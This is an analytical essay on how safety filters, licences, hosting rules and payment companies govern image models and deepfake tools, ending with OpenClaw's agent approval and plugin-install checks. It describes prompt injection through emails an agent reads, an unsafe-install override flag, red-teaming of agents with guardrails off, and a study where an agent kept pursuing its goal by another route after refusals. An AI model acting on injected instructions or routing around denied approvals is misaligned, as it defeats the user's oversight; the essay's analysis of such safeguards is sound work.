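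Black Forest Labs goes further and regulates the process as well as the result. Its *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* requires users either to maintain a filter, the company's or another, to prevent unlawful or infringing content, or to ensure that images are reviewed for such content before anyone distributes or displays them. A hobbyist who checks each image before sending it to a friend would seem to comply without a filter, but a website that produces thousands of images an hour will in practice need one.

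The company's *FLUX [dev] Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025) require paying customers to make the same choice, but also let Black Forest Labs insist on a filter that it provides or endorses. The company can do this even after a customer has built a product.

Both versions of the duty leave the blocking to the user, and Black Forest Labs cannot watch what happens on a private computer. If it learns of a breach, it can rely on the non-commercial licence, which ends automatically when someone breaks its terms and requires that person to stop using the model. The licence also forbids users to circumvent the company's protections, and it covers modified versions of the model.

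The licence gives no rights to third parties, so only Black Forest Labs can enforce it. A person shown in a fake intimate image cannot sue someone for failing to run the filter that the licence required, though they may have a claim under other laws.

These terms also explain why FLUX.2 [dev], the largest model in the family, is open-weight rather than open-source. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* (2026) notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, has not approved the model's licence, and that the company has not published the training data or training code.

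Black Forest Labs released two of the five models, FLUX.2 [klein] 4B and its base version, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not require filters. People may use, change and redistribute the models for any purpose if they keep the required notices. This permission is irrevocable, so the company cannot add a filtering requirement to these copies later. Using the models to make child abuse material is still a crime.

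Black Forest Labs does not explain why it chose Apache 2.0 for these two models. They are the smallest, and the klein models had the fewest vulnerabilities in Cinder's tests. But the company expects the klein models to be the ones most people run on their own computers, where nobody else is likely to add a filter. The most permissive licence therefore applies where filtering depends most on users choosing to do it. The choice is defensible if the protections in the weights hold up, but the company did not test them on modified models.

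Apache 2.0 also covers the code of Stable Diffusion's original checker. nroggendorff's *Delete safety_checker.py* proposed removing all 137 lines of it from a demo on Hugging Face. The checker's licence allows this, regardless of the model licence's terms for images.

### Classifiers that leave the decision to someone else

Developers of language models often publish a safety classifier as a separate model, such as Meta's Llama Guard. Whoever builds the classifier into an application decides whether to refuse flagged text, warn the user, or only record the result. *DiffGuard* (2024) proposes a text-based filter for image models. A filter that checks the user's prompt can save computing time by refusing a request before the model generates an image, but it cannot detect nudity in an image generated from an innocent prompt.

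With a separate classifier, a children's website, a hospital and a research laboratory can use the same model weights and each set its own threshold. Error rates matter as much as in a built-in filter, but each deployer can measure them on its own users' prompts. Diffusers replaced flagged images with a black square for everyone, and the developer who wanted a clickable overlay had objected to this uniform response.

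The drawback of leaving the checker out by default is that a deployer who does nothing has no protection. In the discussion about adding the checker to version 2.1, the owner of a start-up asked how much time it would add per image, because the company generated many images and had no time to experiment. Someone that short of time may well leave the checker out, but would have left it running when it was on by default.

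Replicate, which runs models for customers, says in *Safety checking* that it keeps the safety checker on for people who use SDXL and Flux through its website. It lets programmers who connect their own software turn the checker off because it sometimes flags harmless pictures. Programmers who do so become responsible for deciding what to block.

### Artists, private users and people in the pictures

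The case for letting users override a filter is strongest for images that don't depict a real person. Nudes have a long history in art, and an adult who generates one at home harms no one. Leu and colleagues consider filters necessary but warn that the bias they found adds to existing concerns about algorithms that censor art showing the female body. An average error rate includes people who draw landscapes and may never see a mistake, so it understates the burden on a painter who works with nudes and will meet mistakes every day.

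Comparing a model to a brush works less well for pictures of real people. Few painters could paint a neighbour undressed so convincingly that it passed for a photograph, and none could make hundreds of such pictures in an afternoon. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, writing about Unstable Diffusion, notes that a model can also produce endless variations of a picture, which defeats systems that recognize known images by their digital fingerprints. It also points out that artists can be victims, because users who find that an artist's name improves their sexual pictures will put it in their prompts, whether or not the artist wants the association.

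A nudity filter can't distinguish a painter's work from an abuser's, because consent is not visible in a picture. Blocking all nudity stops both people, and both will turn the filter off if they can. It is still reasonable to let users override the original checker on a private computer, because it produces false positives. The argument for an override is much weaker on a public service, where the operator can keep the filter on for everyone and review complaints from artists.

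Removing sexual images from the training data places a heavier burden on art. Mostaque's answer that users can fine-tune the model is only partly reassuring, because fine-tuning takes time and equipment, and abusers can use it to restore the capability just as artists can. The restriction does stop people who would misuse the model if it took no effort. For sexual images of children, that is enough to justify it, because no artistic or private interest in making them deserves protection. Keeping sexual images and images of children from being combined in one model's training data also reduces the risk, even when nobody runs a filter.

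For adults, the better target is the one Cinder's judges used, a sexual picture of someone identifiable. Training a model to refuse to undress the person in a photograph restricts painters very little, since they can still ask for an imaginary figure or work from a person who has agreed to pose. The model will also wrongly refuse some people who want to edit pictures of themselves, but that is a small loss compared with the harm to someone who never agreed to appear. Developers could measure these wrongful refusals by testing harmless requests alongside the attacks.

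## Hosting platforms, copies and filters imposed from outside

A maintainer who leaves a content filter out of a program may have to add one to keep the program on GitHub. GitHub's staff have no vote in the project, but they can disable its repository, which holds the code and its history. The maintainer then loses the page where people find the program, report faults and get new versions. Downloaded copies keep working, but projects that fetch the code from that page may break. GitHub's slides for the developer conference FOSDEM list the "network effects of takedowns" among the reasons to moderate code carefully.

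### GitHub's rule on synthetic media

In spring 2024 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a US campaign group, told GitHub that it would include the site on a list due out on 10 April. In its letter, NCOSE (2024) blamed GitHub's "developer-first" moderation for the spread of projects that make sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people. On 18 April jessephus (2024), a GitHub employee, opened a pull request (a proposed change that other users can discuss) to add a rule on such projects to the site's policies.

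GitHub explained the proposal in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI*, citing that year's elections and several well-known cases of fake intimate images but not mentioning the campaign. The draft banned projects "designed for" using synthetic media to make intimate images without consent, misinformation or disinformation, as well as projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" such use. GitHub based its approach on its malware policy, which bans actively harmful projects but allows people to share dangerous code for security research. The public had until 20 May to comment.

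The first commenter asked whether the rule would ban Stable Diffusion and the programs built around it, since people often use them to make deepfakes. Banning them would remove a great deal of harmless software from GitHub, but the commenter thought the rule would prevent hardly any deepfakes if it allowed them. An employee with the username mlinksva replied that general-purpose tools were exempt and the aim was to limit "tools configured for harm to a mass audience".

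That aim is modest, because someone who can adapt Stable Diffusion does not need a ready-made undressing program. It is still sensible for a host, since many people who would use such a program could not build one.

Another user, limdingwen, asked what would happen if a tool "simply markets itself as something else", and suggested that GitHub target the finished images instead. This objection is harder to answer, because if staff judge a project by its description, its author can rewrite the description without changing the code. Targeting images would not help GitHub much either, since people make and share most of them elsewhere.

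Other objections concerned GitHub's power. One commenter accepted a ban on pornographic deepfakes but asked who would decide what counted as misinformation. limdingwen thought governments should settle such questions, given GitHub's global influence. ZzZombo asked why GitHub was acting against AI tools when it had refused to remove programs for cheating in online games. Leokratis asked about models without safety restrictions, which researchers use to study bias. mlinksva replied that research shared in good faith was welcome and that anyone whose project GitHub restricted could appeal.

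ZzZombo's question got no such answer. After a reminder on 16 May, jessephus wrote that GitHub had received the feedback and was "not making any further policy changes at this time". GitHub could have replied that a fake intimate image harms a particular person much more than a cheat harms an opponent, but nobody on its staff did. GitHub had promised only to listen, whereas an IETF chair seeking rough consensus would have had to make sure that someone answered.

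GitHub adopted the rule on 22 May 2024. The comments do not seem to have changed its wording. NCOSE's *An Ecosystem of Exploitation* quoted the adopted rule that October, and the phrase from "designed for" to "suggest in any way" matched the draft. The group wrote that GitHub had "quietly implemented" the rule, an unfair description because the public had a month to comment. The commenters received only explanations. The exemptions for general-purpose tools and research appeared in a blog post and in the discussion, so a developer who read only the rule would miss them.

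### DeepFaceLab's links

DeepFaceLab replaces one face with another in video. Vice links it to viral parodies and an advertisement for the Belgian Football Association. NCOSE says people also used it to make 95% of deepfakes, and that it sent users directly to MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes.

On 21 May, the day before GitHub adopted the rule, DeepFaceLab's author joined the discussion as iperov and said that GitHub was going to remove the project in three days, although it had "no direct links to intimate content". jessephus replied that GitHub had contacted him early "in the spirit of cooperation", hoped he would keep the project public after a few changes, and could give him more time. From then on, GitHub would expect projects not to link to sites that promote and distribute intimate images made without consent.

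The next day, in the thread on GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, iperov reported that GitHub's support staff wanted him to remove his links to MrDeepfakes. He protested that the links led only to the site's forum. GitHub was asking for very little. Removing the links would have meant that visitors to the project were no longer one click away from a site full of abuse, but it would not have changed what DeepFaceLab could do.

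iperov also warned that removing such projects would drive developers underground and leave researchers without the fakes they need to train deepfake detectors. Researchers do need examples, but they don't need a link to MrDeepfakes to get them. His threat was more worrying. He had spent years on a new face-swapping method and said he would now give it only to "VIP customers". If developers respond to a host's rule by closing their software, abusers may still be able to buy it, but researchers can no longer inspect it.

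It is unclear how the dispute ended. NCOSE counted DeepFaceLab among the projects GitHub had removed by October 2024, but the public discussion includes only the demand about links, and the details were in a private support ticket. MrDeepfakes itself closed in May 2025 when a "critical service provider" permanently ended its service, according to a notice on the site that 404 Media reproduced.

### The 2025 rewrite

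In September 2025 GitHub proposed moving the rule into a separate policy. It announced the proposal at the end of a blog post about a US Supreme Court copyright case, which may explain why it drew little attention. In five weeks the pull request received no objections, only an automated summary, the words "Double check" and a thumbs-up. GitHub adopted the change on 23 October.

| | Rule adopted in May 2024 | Rule adopted in October 2025 |
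|---|---|---|
| Forbidden purposes | Intimate images without consent; misinformation and disinformation | Intimate images without consent; child sexual abuse material; violent extremist content |
| Tools | Synthetic or manipulated media | Language models as well |
| How staff judge a project | Explained in a blog post and comments | A list of factors in the rule |

Under GitHub's current policy, staff are to consider a project in context. They may look at how its developers have configured and marketed it, its documentation, the sites it links to and the help its maintainers give users. They may also consider "any other relevant facts", so the list doesn't limit them much. The policy is still an improvement for developers, who can now read there that links count, which iperov learned from a support ticket. An author cannot rely on a new description alone because configuration counts too,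 which partly answers limdingwen.

GitHub said it was adding child abuse material and extremist content to its rule on tools "in accordance with international laws", but did not name the laws. It did not announce that it was also removing disinformation from the rule. A separate GitHub policy still bars users from posting misleading manipulated media, but a tool for making such media no longer breaks the rule on tools. The change removes the part of the 2024 rule that required GitHub to judge what was true, although nothing shows that the earlier objections were the reason.

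### ReActor with and without a filter

ReActor copies a face from one picture onto a person in another. Its developer, Gourieff, made one version for the Stable Diffusion web UI and another for ComfyUI, a program in which users build an image generator by connecting parts called nodes. The web UI version began as a fork of an older extension, sd-webui-roop, according to GitHub's *Gourieff sd-webui-reactor Discussions*.

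At the top of ReActor's project page, Gourieff advertised the extension as having many improvements "and without NSFW filter (uncensored, use it on your own responsibility)". Gourieff wrote that it was aimed at "highly developed intellectual people, not at perverts", that mature people could judge what was good or bad, and that no filter would help everyone else. Gourieff also asked users to get consent from any real person whose face they used and to label the result as a deepfake.

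By asking for consent on the page, Gourieff recognized that a picture can harm someone other than the user, but relied entirely on users to obtain that consent.

GitHub blocked ReActor, probably in 2025. RunComfy's *ReActor Node for ComfyUI* dates the original node's last update to 6 January 2025, so the block presumably came later, at least seven months after the rule took effect. By then the node had about 1,780 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark or recommend a project.

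The replacement was also on GitHub. ComfyDeploy's *How comfyui-reactor-node works in ComfyUI?* reproduces its description, which called it "SFW-Friendly" and "based on blocked ReActor" and said that it now had a nudity detector. The reason given in the list of changes for version 0.5.2 was "NSFW-detector to not violate GitHub rules". Gourieff did not say there which rule the old version had broken. The advertised lack of a filter is the most likely explanation, because mlinksva had said in 2024 that staff would consider how a project described its intended use.

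ReActor went from having no check to blocking without an override, although its maintainer, Gourieff, had argued publicly that filters were useless. Gourieff still controlled the code and wrote or chose every line of the new version, but had to either include a detector or leave GitHub.

Like any nudity filter, the detector cannot establish consent, and GitHub's rule is about consent. But nudity is a better warning sign in a face-swapping program than in a general image generator, because the face usually belongs to a real person.

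#### Requests to loosen the detector

Users soon asked for changes. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / gourieff/comfyui-reactor issues and pull requests* lists the proposals made during 2025:

- agarzon proposed letting users set the detector's threshold. The proposal was still open about three months later.
- mikana0918 proposed removing the detector and changing the project's description. That proposal is closed, without the "accepted" label that Gourieff gives to changes he takes.
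- zyh011227 proposed a change to reactor_sfw.py, apparently the file that contains the detector. Gourieff rejected it.
- Quaggles fixed an error that the detector caused when ComfyUI started, and fofr made ReActor download the detector only when someone first used it. Gourieff accepted both.

Gourieff therefore accepted fixes that made the detector less of a nuisance, but accepted no proposal to weaken or remove it. An adjustable threshold would be a reasonable request for an ordinary project. Several people had reported that ReActor gave them black pictures, in one case "without any error message", and the detector is one possible cause. But GitHub considers how a project is configured, and letting users raise the threshold until nothing triggers the detector is close to letting them turn it off. A maintainer who has already lost one repository has good reason to refuse.

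GitHub could have made this easier by publishing what it expects of a detector, such as whether users may adjust it and how many harmless pictures it may block. Without that, Gourieff had to guess, and it was safer to guess that GitHub wanted a stricter detector.

#### Why a fork may need another host

A fork normally ends a dispute by letting both sides keep their own version. Gourieff didn't need anyone's permission to build an unfiltered program on sd-webui-roop, and mikana0918 doesn't need Gourieff's permission to build one on the new ReActor. But GitHub's rule applies to every fork on GitHub, so developers who won't accept it have to move to another host, as iperov threatened to do.

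ReActor's web UI version had 243 forks on GitHub, and unfiltered copies still existed after the block. But these copies are harder to find, and users have to trust whoever maintains them. Most people who search for ReActor will find the version with the detector, so the block changed what they get by default.

### Rules and payment companies at model hosts

Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, host thousands of LoRAs. These are small add-on files that let a model reproduce a particular style, object or person. Someone who wants pictures of an actress can download a LoRA of her face and use it with Stable Diffusion or FLUX.

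Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, which they treated as deepfake models after checking what the tag meant in practice. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. Not all the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The same team then hand-labelled 15,349 of the more popular Stable Diffusion and FLUX variants on both sites. They found 2,081 models of identifiable people, 96% of which depicted women. For ethical reasons they generated no pictures, so their figures measure how many models were available and how often people downloaded them, but not how many fake intimate images anyone made.

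At the time, Hugging Face banned sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and also "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented". Hawkins and colleagues thought all the deepfake models there probably broke the second rule, because none of their pages mentioned consent. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but not the models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by showing only sample pictures that weren't suggestive.

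Yet Hugging Face's stricter rule did not keep such models out. Hawkins and colleagues found 197 in their sample, including about one in seven of the FLUX variants on the site. Civitai had far more, 1,884, but it also shows that a host can keep models out by enforcing a rule. It had banned photorealistic models of children and reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making child abuse material. The researchers found no photorealistic models of children there.

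#### Civitai's change of policy

Civitai changed its policy on models of real people under pressure from its card payment processors. Earlier in 2025, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported, it banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped uploaders from earning money on models of real people and made those models harder to find. On 20 May it announced that its payment provider had stopped serving it despite these changes.

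Two days later Civitai banned all depictions of real people regardless of context, even pictures suitable for children. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said the site had to finish it that week. Uploaders had "a short period of time" to retrieve their files.

According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Civitai also complained of "an increasingly strict regulatory landscape" and cited the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed on 19 May. *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2025) explains that the Act forbids anyone to knowingly publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. It also requires websites and apps to set up a procedure for removing such images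 after a complaint.

The payment partners' demand explains both the ban on every picture of a real person and the one-week deadline. The Act does not explain either, though it may have made Civitai and its payment partners more nervous. Neither a model itself nor a respectable portrait is an intimate image. Tensor.Art, a similar site, later restricted pornographic and celebrity models too, and 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that payment companies were again the reason.

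Payment companies thus achieved in a few weeks what Civitai's own rules had not. They were also much less accountable than GitHub. Civitai's users could not comment on the demand or appeal to whoever had made it, and 404 Media could not name the provider. The ban was also broad, removing models of Vladimir Putin that someone might have used for satire and any model whose subject had consented.

### What removal achieves

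Removing software from hosting platforms has long been only partly effective. In 2019 GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, an early program that turned photos of clothed people into fake nudes, but the Daily Dot reported that it kept spreading elsewhere.

Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after banning them. Volunteers had saved many of these models, and 404 Media traced more than 5,000 to Hugging Face in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face did not answer the reporter's questions. The models were still there more than a week after the report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

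These figures suggest that about one deleted model in ten reappeared on Hugging Face. The true share is probably higher, because both numbers are minimums and more copies may exist on other sites or private computers. But the copies were harder to find, since many had meaningless names such as "Test model" and would not have appeared in a Hugging Face search for an actress's name. The deletions therefore removed an easy source for casual users, such as a teenager who wanted a picture of a celebrity, but had little effect on committed collectors.

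404 Media wrote that nothing in Hugging Face's policy explicitly forbade models of real people, although Hawkins and colleagues had concluded that all such models probably violated the policy. Hugging Face could settle the question by adding one sentence to its policy. Until it does, its staff can defend either removing such a model or leaving it up.

#### Tools that nobody advertises for abuse

In 2026 researchers examined both what tools on Hugging Face would do and how uploaders described them. A Space is a page on Hugging Face where visitors can run a model in their browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), by the nonprofit AI Forensics, tested the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest on 25 June. Each was given one plain, undisguised request to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did so.

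The test covered only nine Spaces and one request, but these were the tools a visitor would find first. AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces to see what people asked for. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualize a person. About 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output.

A rule like GitHub's would have missed most of this, because an image editor that can undress people in photos need not be designed or advertised for that purpose. The same editor also removes red-eye and changes backgrounds. Face-swapping phone apps raise the same problem. beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026) describes a working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who tested 155 apps marketed as harmless fun and found that 109 could produce fake nudes.

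An output check on a Space, however, gives Hugging Face a remedy that GitHub lacks for ReActor, because visitors can't edit what runs there and so can't remove the check. In August AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such pictures, and used it to find some that do. Hugging Face could use a similar test to decide which Spaces need a filter, and leave the underlying model available.

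Outside pressure has grown since the audit. Two days after the audit appeared, a letter to Hugging Face published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress cited the seven Spaces and included questions about the company's content policy. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* notes that the EU and the UK are moving to ban undressing apps.

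#### Where users go instead

Many people who want these pictures never visit a model host. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites where a visitor could upload a photograph of a real person and receive a nude image of that person. Together they had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Most offered some pictures free and charged as little as a dollar for more.

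ISD collected its data between December 2025 and March 2026, well after Civitai's ban. It had no comparable count from before the ban, so its data can't show whether the ban changed traffic to these sites. The count does show that a very large supply remained after Civitai removed models from its platform.

Pressure from payment companies works less well on undressing sites. Many display familiar card logos to look trustworthy but send the payment through a cryptocurrency intermediary. Civitai gave in because it wanted to remain a legitimate business that could accept cards, while the owner of an undressing site has much less to lose.

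ISD did find one change after companies acted. In March 2026, its researchers could easily find undressing apps in Apple's and Google's stores by searching for the usual terms. By June, the same searches no longer showed them. The face-swapping study suggests that other apps that can do the same thing may remain under more innocent names.

Removal probably works best where supply depends on a few people. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 users had uploaded all the celebrity models on Civitai. One of them had uploaded 975, while half had uploaded just one each. They recommend banning the most active uploaders, which would reduce the number of new models and affect few other people. They also suggest that hosts ask for evidence of consent before accepting a model of a real person. Civitai could then have kept the models it deleted of people who were willing to be depicted.

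### Mistakes and appeals

Hosts also remove software that people use for kind purposes. In January 2025 DJHanceNL, who works in a nursing home, wrote in GitHub's discussion about an 88-year-old resident with early dementia who missed her husband. DJHanceNL had used a face-swapping program to put him into a few minutes of virtual-reality video, and the resident asked to see it again and again until the headset's battery died. Some people would find this troubling because her husband could not consent, but it is very different from the abuse that GitHub's rule is meant to stop.

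ReActor's new detector would probably have allowed that video, which is a good argument for GitHub's approach. When a program has real uses, asking for a detector burdens its honest users much less than a permanent ban. A program that exists only to undress people in photographs has no honest users to protect, so GitHub can reasonably remove it even if copies turn up elsewhere.

A developer whose project is blocked has little protection if GitHub makes a mistake. GitHub promises to restrict content as narrowly as possible and to let users appeal, but it also decides the appeals, and a developer who loses can only comply or leave. By contrast, Rust's moderators and the IETF's steering group both answer to someone outside their own group.

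The people in the pictures are in an even weaker position. Civitai and Hugging Face both let people ask for a model's removal, but they first have to know that a model of them exists. A person whose face is in a file called "Test model" will probably never find out, so a host that searches for such models itself helps them more than any complaints form.

GitHub already publishes the valid copyright notices it receives and the government requests that lead it to remove content under local law. Gourieff's notes suggest that GitHub blocked ReActor under its own rules, in which case neither collection would include it. GitHub could also publish the decisions it makes under its own rules, with the reason for each block and the change that would lift it. Gourieff could then have shown agarzon whether GitHub allowed an adjustable threshold.

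## Approval rules and install checks in open-source agent frameworks

A chatbot's bad advice usually does no harm until someone follows it, but an agent acts on its own. It may run a command on the user's computer, overwrite a file, send a message in the user's name or install a plugin that gives it new abilities. Some of these actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so many agents ask the user first. But the person who approves a command didn't write it and may not understand it.

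OpenClaw's developers have had to settle these questions quickly and in public. It is a personal assistant that runs on the user's own devices and takes instructions through messaging services such as Slack and Telegram. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports that it had about 388,000 stars by late August 2026 and describes it as the fastest-growing project in the site's history.

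### One command, from request to log

Suppose a user has set OpenClaw to ask before it runs unfamiliar commands, and then tells it to tidy a folder of photographs. The agent decides to run a script, `python3 tidy.py`, on the user's Mac. A central process called the gateway controls the agent, and a program called a node runs commands on the Mac. The June 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes what happens next:

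1. OpenClaw compares the command with the agent's allowlist. A command on the list runs without a question, but this one is new.
2. The gateway stores a plan with the exact command, the folder to run it in and the session it belongs to. It then sends an approval request to the user.
3. The user allows the command once, allows it always, or denies it. If OpenClaw needs an answer and can't reach anyone, it denies the command by default.
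4. After an approval, the gateway sends the stored plan to the node. If the agent has changed the command or the folder in the meantime, the gateway rejects the run. OpenClaw also refuses if the script itself has changed since the approval.
5. When the command finishes, OpenClaw posts a message to the agent's session, labelled with the approval's ID so that someone can trace the run back to the decision. After a denial, it tells the agent that the command didn't run.

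Without the fourth step, a user could approve one script and a different one could run. The protection is incomplete because a script can load other code that OpenClaw has not examined. If OpenClaw cannot identify exactly one file to check, it refuses the run.

Denying an agent's command blocks that command but doesn't change the agent's goal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make approval decisions, one interviewee refused several requests and watched the agent carry on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still staying within the limit.

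Since OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026), each approval request has had one lasting record shared by the user's browser and phone, and the first valid answer settles the request. Stopping the agent's run cancels its open requests.

### One trusted user per agent

Many OpenClaw users will never see such a request, because by default OpenClaw runs commands on the user's computer without asking. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". By contrast, if the user picks no safety mode, Docker's agent automatically approves tools that only read data and asks about everything else.

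OpenClaw's default is based on the assumption that its users are trusted. In February 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) described a personal assistant with "one trusted operator boundary per gateway". The current version also allows for a team whose members trust one another. Anyone who can message an agent can use its tools, so a stranger in a group chat could ask it to read the owner's files. For users who don't trust each other, OpenClaw's documentation calls for separate gateways, ideally on separate machines.

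The assumption about who gives the instructions is reasonable for one person at home, but it doesn't cover what the agent reads. A stranger can hide instructions to the agent in an email that the owner asks it to summarize, an attack known as prompt injection. OpenClaw's maintainers do not count prompt injection as a vulnerability unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. They advise operators to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit what it can reach. An owner who keeps the default and has no sandbox has done little to limit that access.

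### The release that began to block plugins

OpenClaw runs installed plugins inside its own process and trusts their code, according to GitLab's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026). An installed plugin can therefore do more damage than a single command, so installation is the best time to stop a bad one. The trade site HEAL Security (2026) reports that OpenClaw added a scanner for dangerous code on 7 February 2026. For the first weeks, the scanner mostly issued warnings.

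A user named davidluzsilva then reported that a plugin could still be installed when the scan failed. In GitHub's *Security Scan Failure Does Not Block Plugin Installation (Fail-Open)* (2026), the maintainers accepted the flaw as real but rated it low in severity, because the user had to choose an untrusted package and could see that the scan had failed. This reasoning fits users who read warnings, but NVD's *CVE-2026-41377*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes users who go ahead "despite visible scan warnings".

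The maintainers wrote the fix on 30 and 31 March and shipped it in version 2026.3.31. They also went further than the report required. According to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026), both failed scans and critical findings would "fail closed by default", for plugins and for some of the software that skills (packages that teach the agent a task) depend on. To continue, a user had to add the option `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install`.

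It is hard to tell who decided to block these installs. Many entries in the release notes give the number of a proposal that people could discuss, but this one doesn't, and neither the notes nor the advisory names who approved the change. No earlier release warned users that installs would be refused, whereas PyTorch's users had about six months of warnings. Blocking without warning made sense for failed scans, because an attacker can cause one on purpose, but it made less sense for critical findings, which also turn up in legitimate plugins.

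In *Security Gates With No Keys*, Wu Long described how OpenClaw refused to install a plugin because its code could start other programs. Starting other programs was the plugin's purpose, because it connected OpenClaw to coding tools. Wu Long tried the override mentioned in the release notes, but OpenClaw refused that too. Wu Long did not object to OpenClaw scanning plugins and asked only for a documented way to say "I reviewed this, I accept the risk."

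One complaint isn't enough to tell how often the override failed. At least one publisher told users to keep it on for every manual installation, in *Privateclaw Plugin Setup* on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for plugins and skills. ClawHub's automatic audit marked the instructions down for not warning users about the risk.

#### Two months later

OpenClaw's *2026.6.2* (2026) later replaced the scanner's power to block with an install policy that each operator sets, and OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) reported the change on 4 June. This time the release notes give a proposal number and credit joshavant, apparently Josh Avant, who works for the OpenClaw Foundation. They do not explain why the maintainers made the change.

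OpenClaw's *Install plugins* describes the current policy, which can allow an installation, warn about it or block it. No option overrides a block. After a warning, a user at the keyboard has to type the plugin's name to continue, and OpenClaw then checks the plugin again.

| Version | Critical finding or failed check | How a user can proceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2026.3.28 and earlier | Installation could continue | No override needed |
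| 2026.3.31 | OpenClaw refuses | Add the "unsafe" option |
| 2026.6.2 | The operator's policy replaces the scanner's block | Satisfy or change the policy |
| Current rules | The policy allows, warns or blocks; a failed policy check also stops the installation | Acknowledge a warning; a block or failed check has no override |

This answers most of Wu Long's complaint, because whoever writes the policy can also change it. Employees can't change a policy their company writes, which is presumably what the company wants. OpenClaw still accepts the old "unsafe" option but ignores it, so instructions like Privateclaw's are now harmless without being edited.

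One weakness of the new arrangement is that most home users will not write a policy. OpenClaw still refuses releases that ClawHub has blocked and asks for confirmation before installing from elsewhere, but a confirmation shows only that the user meant to use that source. The check itself also had to be secured, as with PyTorch's restricted loader. OSV's *CVE-2026-62193* (2026) describes a flaw in versions 2026.6.5 to 2026.6.8 that could let an installation skip the policy.

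### What the project's figures leave out

In an undated post on OpenClaw's website, Steinberger counted 1,309 security advisories on GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or about twelve a day. The maintainers had published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid, which leaves 28 in neither group. They published 14 of the 109 advisories marked critical (about 13%) and closed the other 95. They published about 43% of those not marked critical.

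Steinberger blames people who want a famous project on their CVs, and gives examples of reports that amount to "plugins execute code". The figures don't measure how safe OpenClaw is, because the maintainers sort reports by a trust model they wrote themselves. With a different model, they would sort the same 1,309 reports differently. Under their model, a report is invalid if it assumes that hostile people share one agent, though someone who does share an agent with a hostile person can still lose their files.

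The figures also exclude attacks and people still running a version with a published flaw. Steinberger says new reports have dropped as the software got safer. That may be true, but a public list of the kinds of reports the maintainers will close would also discourage people from submitting them.

The post also reports that the team closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in the month before publication. About 460 of these, or roughly two-thirds, were appeals from skill authors whose work had been wrongly given the automatic "suspicious" flag.

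Handling 460 appeals is a lot of work for a small team, but the number doesn't give a false-positive rate, because Steinberger does not say how many harmless skills the scanner checked. It would be 1% of 46,000 harmless skills or 10% of 4,600. The count also leaves out authors who gave up without appealing and malicious skills that were never flagged. The earlier arithmetic suggests that even a good scanner can produce mostly false alarms when malware is rare, so the appeals don't prove that the flag is useless, but they do show that a flagged skill shouldn't be removed without giving its author a quick way to respond.

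### "Agents of Chaos" and unsafe settings

"Agents of Chaos", a paper, drew wide attention in February 2026. Twenty researchers had attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Steinberger concedes in the same OpenClaw post that they found "ugly failures", but he objects to how they presented the results. By his account, they gave the agents administrator powers and broad shell access, turned off the guardrails, used no sandbox, and then wrote as if users got this setup "out of the box". The researchers later added a short acknowledgment that the guardrails had been off, but the headlines did not change.

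He also thinks they misused the software. He built OpenClaw for one trusted person per agent, so anyone who shares an agent with someone they distrust also gives that person access to its tools. He calls this "the design, not a hidden auth bug".

Steinberger is right that such an experiment can't show how often ordinary users come to harm. Testing an agent with its guardrails off is still useful because it shows what the model will do when nothing else stops it. OpenClaw's own documentation tells operators to plan for a model that attackers can manipulate, and they can't plan well without knowing how it fails.

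Steinberger's complaint about the settings is only partly convincing. Somebody chose to grant administrator powers and disable guardrails, but broad shell access is much closer to what users get by default. OpenClaw's current *Exec approvals* documentation lists "full" as the default for commands on the user's machine and "off" as the default for asking, so the agent can run commands without asking unless its owner changes the settings. Steinberger advises groups and companies to "turn on sandboxing", so an operator has to do that too. The documentation is newer than the experiment, and the defaults may have been different in February.

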